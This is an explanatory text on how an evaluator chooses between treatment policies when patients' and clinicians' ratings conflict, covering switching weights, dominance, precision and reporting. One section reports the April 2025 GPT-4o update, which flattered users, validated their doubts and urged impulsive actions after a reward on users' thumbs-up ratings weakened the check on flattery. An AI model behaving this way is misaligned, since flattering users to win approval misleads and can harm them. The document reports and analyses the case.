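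In **deliberation**, a small panel hears the evidence, questions patients and clinicians, and discusses what to do. Members can raise questions that a questionnaire treats as settled, such as whether clinicians' ratings should count separately once patients know the risks. But a panel of 15 may not resemble the people it speaks for, and a confident consultant can sway it more than a tired patient. Running two separate panels would show how much the outcome depends on who takes part.

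An **appointed authority**, such as a hospital's ethics committee or a national regulator, can decide quickly and be held responsible for the decision. Its members may not know the right weights any better than anyone else, and clinicians often outnumber patients on such bodies. The members should set the weights before they see the parties' values. In the worked example, anyone who has seen the values can pick the winner by moving the patients' weight from 0.49 to 0.51.

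A hospital can combine these methods by running a choice experiment, giving the results to a panel that proposes weights, and asking its board to adopt or reject those weights and publish its reasons. The experiment then provides evidence about opinions, and the decision stays with people whom patients and staff can hold to account.

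## Choosing and reporting when the ranking depends on the weights

People could argue for months about how much weight to give patients' and clinicians' ratings, so the evaluator should first check whether the weights would change the choice of policy.

### Policies that are worse for everyone

Patients value policy C at 6.0 and clinicians value it at 7.4, in both cases 0.2 points higher than policy A. Economists would say that C dominates A. The hospital can drop A without agreeing on any weights, provided that the gains are larger than the error in estimating them and that C doesn't leave people who gave no ratings, such as caregivers, worse off. B stays on the list because patients prefer it to C.

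A weighted sum can rule out options that are not dominated. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, give an example with four treatments, which score (1, 9), (9, 1), (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6) on two outcomes. Only the fourth is dominated, but no weighted sum picks the third, because at any weight one of the two extreme treatments scores at least 5. Lizotte and Laber would keep the third treatment, since some people may want a moderate option. They might even keep the fourth, which is nearly as good and could suit a patient for a reason missing from the data, such as an allergy. An evaluator should therefore use dominance to draw up the shortlist and apply weights only afterwards.

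### The switching weight

If the choice is between A and B, neither dominates. Under a weighted sum, B wins when the patients' weight is above

w* = clinicians' loss / (patients' gain + clinicians' loss) = 1.2 / (1.2 + 1.2) = 0.50

In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) recommend calculating the range of preferences for which each treatment is best, instead of asking people for exact preferences and returning one recommended treatment. The boundaries between these ranges are the switching weights. Someone whose preferences are close to a boundary can see that the treatments on either side are about equally good for them.

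Governments use the same idea for public spending. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guide to appraising proposals, requires analysts to report "switching values" for the option they prefer. In a worked example from HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, a project needs an initial investment of £2,000,000, and its benefits exceed its costs by £582,000. The switching value of the investment, at which costs would equal benefits, is therefore £2,582,000. Officials who disagree about the exact cost can still approve the project if they all think an overrun of 29% is unlikely.

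Some medical studies also report switching weights. In *Benefit, risk and cost of new oral anticoagulants and warfarin*, dabigatran becomes the preferred drug if the weight on benefits rises to 60 points, and warfarin does if the weight on cost rises to 20. *Benefit-risk assessment of traditional Chinese medicine preparations of sinomenine* gives benefits a weight of 60% and finds that the verdict changes if that weight falls below 40%. The study treats this margin as a sign that its weights are reasonable, but the margin only means that moderate changes to the weight would not change the verdict. A badly chosen weight can also be far from the switching weight.

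The evaluator next asks whether defensible weights fall on both sides of 0.50. A weight is defensible if someone can give a reason for it that does not depend on which policy it favours, for instance that patients bear the side effects. Suppose the hospital's board decided, before seeing any results, that patients should have a weight between 0.6 and 0.75. B wins throughout that range, so the board doesn't need to agree on a single number. If the range were 0.4 to 0.6, the ratings would not settle the choice.

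The verdict on the weight-loss drug rimonabant depended on whose weights the analysts used. The drug left the European market in January 2009 because of serious psychological side effects, including suicide. E, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making*, used rimonabant to compare eight methods of weighing benefits against risks. With "layman" weights, the drug beat a placebo, even when the weights were changed moderately. The result with regulators' weights was much less stable. But the "laymen" were statisticians on the project team, so the stable result is weak evidence of what patients or the public wanted. The researchers present the exercise as a test of methods, not a judgement on the drug's withdrawal.

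### Methods that seem to avoid choosing a weight

One of the eight methods can draw weights at random and report how often each option comes first. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, A and B each come first half the time. This still requires a judgement about the weights, because it assumes that a patient weight of 0.01 is as reasonable as one of 0.5.

Another approach scores each policy at the least favourable weight in a plausible range. For weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest score is 6.36 for A and 6.40 for B, so B ranks slightly higher. With a range from 0 to 1, this approach becomes the worst-off rule. It therefore favours policies that the parties value about equally, which is a moral position too. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, applied this approach to scheduling clinic appointments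 and planning an emergency department. The choice differed from the one based on average weights in 10 of 16 clinic comparisons and 5 of 6 emergency department comparisons.

An algorithm can also learn the weight from data. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated feedback from a community and from physicians on predictions such as whether patients would take their medication. The learned weight moved towards the physicians as the community's feedback became noisier, and towards the community as the physicians' feedback became more biased. Shifting the weight this way makes some sense for a prediction that will turn out right or wrong. When the raters disagree about values, it would give patients less say about their own treatment just because their answers were inconsistent.

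### How precise the switching weight is

Suppose policy A has produced 400 episodes, 320 with L and 80 with H, and both parties rated all of them. Within each treatment, each party's ratings now have a standard deviation of 2, but the averages are the same as before. Moving from A to B shifts 30% of episodes from L to H, so each party's value changes by 0.3 times the difference between its average ratings of H and L. The standard error of that change is

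0.3 × √(2²/320 + 2²/80) = 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075

The patients' gain is therefore 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.05 to 1.35, and the clinicians' loss has the same interval. If the two parties' errors are independent, the standard error of the switching weight is

√2 × 0.075 × 1.2 / (1.2 + 1.2)² = 0.022

The 95% interval for the switching weight runs from about 0.46 to 0.54, and with 1,600 episodes it would narrow to about 0.48 to 0.52. But no amount of data would determine whether patients should have a weight of 0.4 or 0.6.

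The errors may not be independent, because both parties rated the same episodes. If the 80 patients on H had unusually few complications, both parties would rate H too highly. That would exaggerate the patients' gain and understate the clinicians' loss, both of which lower the switching weight. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the interval widens to about 0.45 to 0.55. If some episodes please patients but worry clinicians, for example because of a higher dose, the correlation is negative and the interval narrows. Resampling whole episodes, as for the party values, accounts for the correlation if the evaluator recalculates the switching weight each time. If eight clinicians supplied all 400 ratings, she should also resample the clinicians, since one strict doctor could affect 50 episodes.

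Other uncertainties can matter far more than sampling error:

| What the evaluator assumes | Patients' gain | Clinicians' loss | Switching weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| One clinician point equals two patient points | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| Patients know about the risk of a bleed | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Half of the patients on L did not respond | 0.15 to 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.44 to 0.89 |

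Reporting only "0.50, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.54" would give a false impression of precision. A board that had chosen a range of 0.6 to 0.75 would have a clear answer in the first row but not in the others.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had to choose between users' ratings and experts' doubts when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Most automated tests of the new version looked good. In A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions, the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

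The launch, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call", began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

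Part of the problem probably arose in training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check, which implicitly gave users' approval more weight.

A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer when they read it, possibly before acting on it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, citing four employees, reports that users of the new version were also more likely to come back daily. Return visits are a longer-term measure, but flattery could increase them too.

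The experts' warning was hard to act on because "slightly off" does not describe a particular harm, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. An evaluator who hears such a warning can ask the testers which conversations bothered them, write similar ones in which the user proposes a bad plan, and count how often each version of the model agrees with the plan. Accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

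OpenAI then changed its review process. It said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases run an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

This case doesn't prove that experts should always prevail. It became famous because the experts were right, and OpenAI does not say in its account how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Users can also know things that a company has missed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, users protested, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to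 another model. Their protest was good evidence of the disruption caused by a sudden change, but not of whether GPT-4o was good for them.

### What to do when the conflict remains

If defensible weights favour different policies, the evaluator has several options besides picking a weight.

She should **gather missing information** when it could move the switching weight out of the defensible range. In the example where half of the patients on L did not respond, a few dozen phone calls could move it that far. Collecting another 1,200 complete episodes would not help a board that considers every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable.

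A **structured discussion** is useful when the parties may be answering different questions, or when nobody knows the reasons for their ratings. In PrOACT-URL, one format that E and colleagues tested, a group works through the problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainties, attitudes to risk and linked decisions. This leaves a clear record of how the group decided, but it takes a long time and does not itself calculate which option is best.

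AI agents are a poor substitute for the participants. Boresta and colleagues had language models play roles such as a clinic's intake staff, its provider and its scheduler, and rate the importance of waiting time, idle time and overtime. Three rounds of discussion could erase or reverse the differences between the roles, whereas simply averaging the scores preserved them. Other agents played patients, physicians and managers choosing between plans for an emergency department, and their choices depended largely on which plan came first. People may not behave the same way, but the evaluator should still record each party's views before and after a discussion.

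When a conflict comes from a specific, serious harm, a **safety limit** can make a policy acceptable to people who still disagree about the weights. Suppose clinicians give H an average of 4 because they rate it 1 for the quarter of patients at high risk of a bleed and 5 for everyone else. The hospital could change policy B so that high-risk patients always receive L. If patients' ratings do not depend on their risk, patients would value the new policy at 6.5 and clinicians at about 6.9. Compared with A, patients gain 0.7 points and clinicians lose about 0.3, so the switching weight falls from 0.50 to 0.32. It would be 0.43 if the hospital also applied the limit to A.

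A **small trial** makes sense when the parties disagree about what a treatment does. Fernandes, Patino and Ferreira (2026) explain in *Evidence-based uncertainty* that researchers may assign treatments at random only if informed experts honestly and reasonably disagree about which is better. This is called community equipoise, and it can exist even if individual clinicians have a preference. If everyone agrees that H relieves more pain and causes more bleeds, a trial cannot settle whether the relief is worth the risk. A small trial can also miss rare harms. A complication that affects 1% of patients has a 37% chance of not occurring among 100 people.

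The hospital can **let each patient choose** when both treatments are acceptable and the consequences fall mainly on the patient. In the worked example every patient would choose H and the clinicians' value would fall to 4, so this is not necessarily a compromise. But real patients differ, and they may care about things clinicians consider minor. Templin and colleagues cite a study of cholesterol-lowering drugs in which patients ranked the method and frequency of taking the drug second and third among six attributes, while providers ranked both last.

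Some policies build each patient's priorities into the recommendation. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) uses a questionnaire to estimate how much a patient cares about a drug's efficacy compared with its toxicity, and it can update the estimate at each stage of treatment. The value of an outcome is

U = p × efficacy score + (1 − p) × toxicity score

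where p is that patient's own weight, between 0 and 1, and higher scores are better on both measures. Updating matters because, as Lizotte and Laber point out, patients may change their priorities after experiencing a treatment.

People can't each choose their own policy for sharing a scarce resource. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), people compare policies for allocating donor hearts on six measures, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. A heart given to one patient isn't available to another, so the same rule has to apply to everyone on the list.

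Finally, the hospital can **keep its current policy** if the evidence for a change is weak or the change would be hard to reverse. Keeping A still favors the clinicians, who prefer it. The evaluator should also check what the current policy is in practice. In *Patient and clinician perspectives on clinical trials in transplant failure*, patients were reluctant to join research that would change their medication, and some clinicians wanted to maintain the status quo. But doctors were already changing these patients' drugs frequently, with little evidence to guide them. A hospital that keeps its policy should say what evidence would lead it to switch and when it will review the decision.

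### What to report

For the 400 episodes, the core of a report could fit in one table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patients' values (95% interval) | A: 5.8 (5.6 to 6.0); B: 7.0 (6.8 to 7.2); change: +1.2 (1.05 to 1.35) |
| Clinicians' values (95% interval) | A: 7.2 (7.0 to 7.4); B: 6.0 (5.8 to 6.2); change: −1.2 (−1.35 to −1.05) |
| Response rates | Both parties rated all 320 episodes with L and all 80 with H |
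| Scale conversion | None in the main result; two shared cases suggest that one clinician point equals two patient points |
| Rule and who chose it | Weighted sum with a patient weight of 0.6 to 0.75, set by the hospital's board before it saw the values |
| Switching weight | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54); 0.67 after the conversion |
| Reasons for dissent | Patients: H is more comfortable. Clinicians: H causes more serious bleeds |

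The report should give the change its own interval because the estimates for A and B come from the same episodes. An evaluator who treated them as independent would get a standard error of 0.16 for each party's change instead of 0.075. The report should also give response rates separately for each party and treatment, since an overall rate of 80% is possible even if only half of the patients on L replied. If the rule is not a weighted sum, the report should state the equivalent threshold, such as the fallback or minimum standard at which the choice changes.

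HM Treasury requires analysts who give some groups more weight to show the unweighted results as well. Its model summary table also gives the reason for each rejection and each option's effects on different groups.

Reporting the result on each measure separately matters even when an overall measure barely changes. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) tests three sets of weights on a health dataset: one favouring the kind of fairness healthcare providers prefer, one favouring the kind public health officials prefer, and one balanced. Accuracy stays between 84.7% and 85.4%, and the paper concludes that people can emphasise their preferred kind of fairness without losing much performance. But providers might well object, because as the weights shift towards the officials' preference, the score on the providers' measure falls from 0.87 to 0.72, while the score on the officials'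 measure rises only from 0.92 to 0.95.

Dissenting reasons should be specific enough for someone to check later. "Clinicians expect more serious bleeds within a year, especially in patients with kidney disease" is more useful than "Clinicians were uneasy about H", because the next evaluator can count the bleeds. The second version would leave her with only a vague warning, like the one OpenAI's managers had in April 2025.
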